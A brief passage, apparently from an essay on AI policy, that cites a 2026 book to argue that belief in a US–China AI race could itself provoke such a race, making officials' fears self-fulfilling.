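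Fear could also create a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of an AI race becomes widely accepted. American officials who believed China was racing would then appear to have been right, although their belief had helped cause the race.
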